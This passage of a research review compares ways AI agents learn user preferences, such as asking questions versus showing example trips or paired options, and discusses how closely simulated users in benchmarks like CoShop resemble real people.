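| Original request, unrevised | 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Ask about preferences | 5.3 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 22 |
| Revise without consulting the traveller | 3.5 | 6.9 | 22.9 | 19 |
| Show one trip outside the request at a time | 15.0 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 35 |
| Test a trade-off with a pair of trips | 12.3 | 14.6 | 28.6 | 26 |
| Reference request with the right trade-off added | 21.5 | 26.5 | 53.8 | 55 |

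F1 was 9.7 points higher when the agent showed single trips than when it asked questions, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 15, mainly because recall was higher. Each time the traveller accepted a trip that the request ruled out, the agent learned that a limit was too strict. Most of the improvement came from the first few units. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Gemini, the scores were 2.6 for asking, 13.8 for single trips and 12.1 for pairs.

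The ranking of the two best methods is less certain than the F1 column suggests. When GPT-6 Luna did the planning instead of Gemini 3.6 Flash, the traveller accepted 40% of the plans based on pairs of trips and 34% of those based on single trips.

The rules also limited what the agent could ask, which matters a lot for interpreting the low score for asking. The agent could ask only which direction the traveller preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was, and not about trade-offs or limits. For Savannah, it asked ten questions, learned that the traveller generally preferred fewer cuisines, and changed nothing. It could not ask, "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were much cheaper?" That question could have been very informative, because the simulated traveller has exact weights. The low score is evidence against asking about attributes one by one, as a simple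 importance rating does, but it is weak evidence about matching or swing weighting.

The budgets were also equal in units but not in the time a person would need. Answering a question about the number of cuisines and judging a three-day itinerary each used one unit, but a real traveller would spend much longer on the itinerary. A fairer comparison for people might allow three or four questions for every trip shown.

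#### When a pair suggests the wrong trade-off

An agent can use the pair method to test a guess about a household, for example that it would give up its cupboard for a big enough saving on heating. The agent could describe two heat pumps that both take up the cupboard and differ only in the yearly saving, 600 euros for one and 300 for the other.

| Verdict on the 600-euro saving | Verdict on the 300-euro saving | What the agent concludes |
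|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | The larger saving makes up for the cupboard |
| Accept | Accept | The household gives up the cupboard even for the smaller saving |
| Reject | Reject | The saving is too small, or the cupboard too valuable |
| Reject | Accept | Something else is affecting the answers |

A direct comparison works only if the two options differ in just one respect. In the Savannah case, the agent guessed that the traveller would accept more cuisines in return for better-rated restaurants. It showed the traveller two trips with differently rated restaurants, and the traveller accepted the better-rated trip and rejected the other. The agent then wrote that trade-off into the request. But meals cost an average of about $51 on the accepted trip and about $64 on the rejected one, and cost was what this traveller cared about.

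The pair method ended with a sensible trade-off on only 28 of the 88 trips. On those 28, its F1 was 20.1, compared with 18.2 for the single-trip method and 23.7 for the reference. On the other 60, its F1 was 8.6, compared with 13.5 for the single-trip method. Testing a trade-off with a pair therefore works well only when the agent has guessed the right trade-off.

#### Agents left to choose for themselves

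Zhang and colleagues also tested 14 agents, each combining a model with a software framework, and let them use the ten units however they liked. The models included Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are newer than most of those in CoShop. One of the Kimi K3 agents had the highest F1, at 14.0, and acceptance ranged from 10% to 47%. In about three-quarters of their actions, the agents asked questions or checked trips on their own, and in only a tenth did they show trips to the traveller.

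Gemini 3.6 Flash had acceptance rates of 31% to 36% when it could choose its own actions, about the same as the 35% when it could only show single trips. Forcing it to show trips improved the revised request but not the traveller's final plan, because the revised request allowed many bad trips as well as good ones.

In a second set of tests, on shopping, the reference was no longer clearly the best. With one planner, the user accepted 47% of the planner's choices when Claude Opus 4.6 revised the requests, compared with 38% for the reference. The reference did better with the other planner. The comparison of asking and showing covered only travel.

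Few results exist for even newer models. Saracay and colleagues have released CoShop as a software package that lets others test any model, but it has no public ranking. The package's simulated shopper runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 by default, whereas the published results used gpt-oss-120b, so new scores might differ from the published ones for reasons unrelated to the agent. Current models may well manage these conversations better, but GPT-5.2's tendency to stop early suggests that greater general ability doesn't guarantee this.

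### What a described option can teach

The direct comparison questions "Fewer cuisines or more?" and "this trip or that one?" had very different results. The trips were described with their prices, ratings and restaurants, so a traveller could see the available trade-off, such as three cuisines with meals at $46. The question about cuisines didn't include this information.

Like decision analysts and example-critiquing programs, an assistant could do the same for heating by showing the household two full quotes for its own house.

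The simulations differ in who learns from a comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the traveller's weights never change, so the agent learns the trade-off. In CoShop, the shopper learns, but only because a rule makes an example reveal a preference. The evidence that comparisons teach real people comes from other studies. Hsee's students learned from a second CD changer roughly what an explanation would have taught them, and Hoeffler and Ariely found modest signs that hard choices steady people's preferences. The sweater study found that people often state a preference after seeing examples, but it dealt with one feature at a time, so it didn't address how much of one feature they would give up for another.

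Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students to judge trade-offs. Each student read about six travellers and chose which of two trips each traveller would prefer, one that met the original request or one that broke it but offered something else. In half the cases the traveller valued what was offered, and in the other half the description listed it as unimportant. The students chose the trip that broke the request 70% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second. The simulated traveller's choice matched that of most students in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the students were tied in the other.

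This supports the way the simulator adds up gains and losses. It doesn't show that travellers learn their own trade-offs from seeing trips, because the students were applying priorities someone else had written for them. Even then, the students turned down 30% of the exchanges that the formula rated as acceptable. Travellers without a written list of priorities would probably disagree with the formula more often.

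### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to contact an AI customer service agent about 165 airline and shopping problems, then gave the same problems to 31 simulated users.

The simulated users were too easy to deal with. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. So the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated the agent more generously afterwards, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

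Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of how closely simulated users resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Models with better general capabilities were not reliably better at playing a user. However, the human participants were acting out written instructions, so the index measures how well a program imitates people playing a role. Customers with their own money and half-formed wishes might behave differently from both the simulators and the participants.

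The results can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. On average, the three best agents in CoShop are within about 9 points of each other, so a different simulator might change their order. Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulators worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

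The simulators in CoShop and DiscoverLLM have rules that make users unsure, which corrects one fault of simulated users but leaves others. CoShop's shopper always asks for more detail about a promising item and, if the agent invents a product, tells it to check the catalogue. The simulated traveller in Zhang and colleagues' study judges ten itineraries without getting bored or making a mistake, whereas a real person might accept the third just to be finished.

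### Preferences written in advance

In all of these tests, the preferences exist before the conversation starts, which makes scoring possible but limits what the scores can mean. An open question fails to bring out "cat" in DiscoverLLM because Kim and colleagues wrote that rule, and CoShop's shopper needs an explanation for some features because Saracay and colleagues designed it that way. Neither result is evidence about how people's minds work. The researchers did find that, with such users, agents ask questions when they should show the user something, and rarely explain.

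The finding is useful if some real users are like that, and the sweater study suggests that some are. But this kind of simulator can't help decide between the discovery and construction accounts, because it is built on the assumption that one of them is true. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form or change their preferences as they see options, and that their method can't show which kind of interaction works best when "the target itself moves".

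If an agent mentions carbon-fibre plates and the simulated runner in ACCORD asks for them, the agent gets credit because the plates were on the hidden list. A real runner who asks for the plates may have found something suitable, or may be responding to an impressive phrase. A company that trains its assistant to get this response can't tell from the conversation whether the assistant is good at advising people or only at selling to them.

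Researchers could write a simulated user whose preference weights shift with the order in which the agent presents the options. They would then have no single set of preferences to score the agent against, but they could measure how far the agent's choices moved the user and whether two equally helpful agents left the same user wanting different things. They would still need data from people to set a realistic size for the shift. They could collect it, for instance, by randomly varying which option an assistant shows first and asking the same people again some weeks later.
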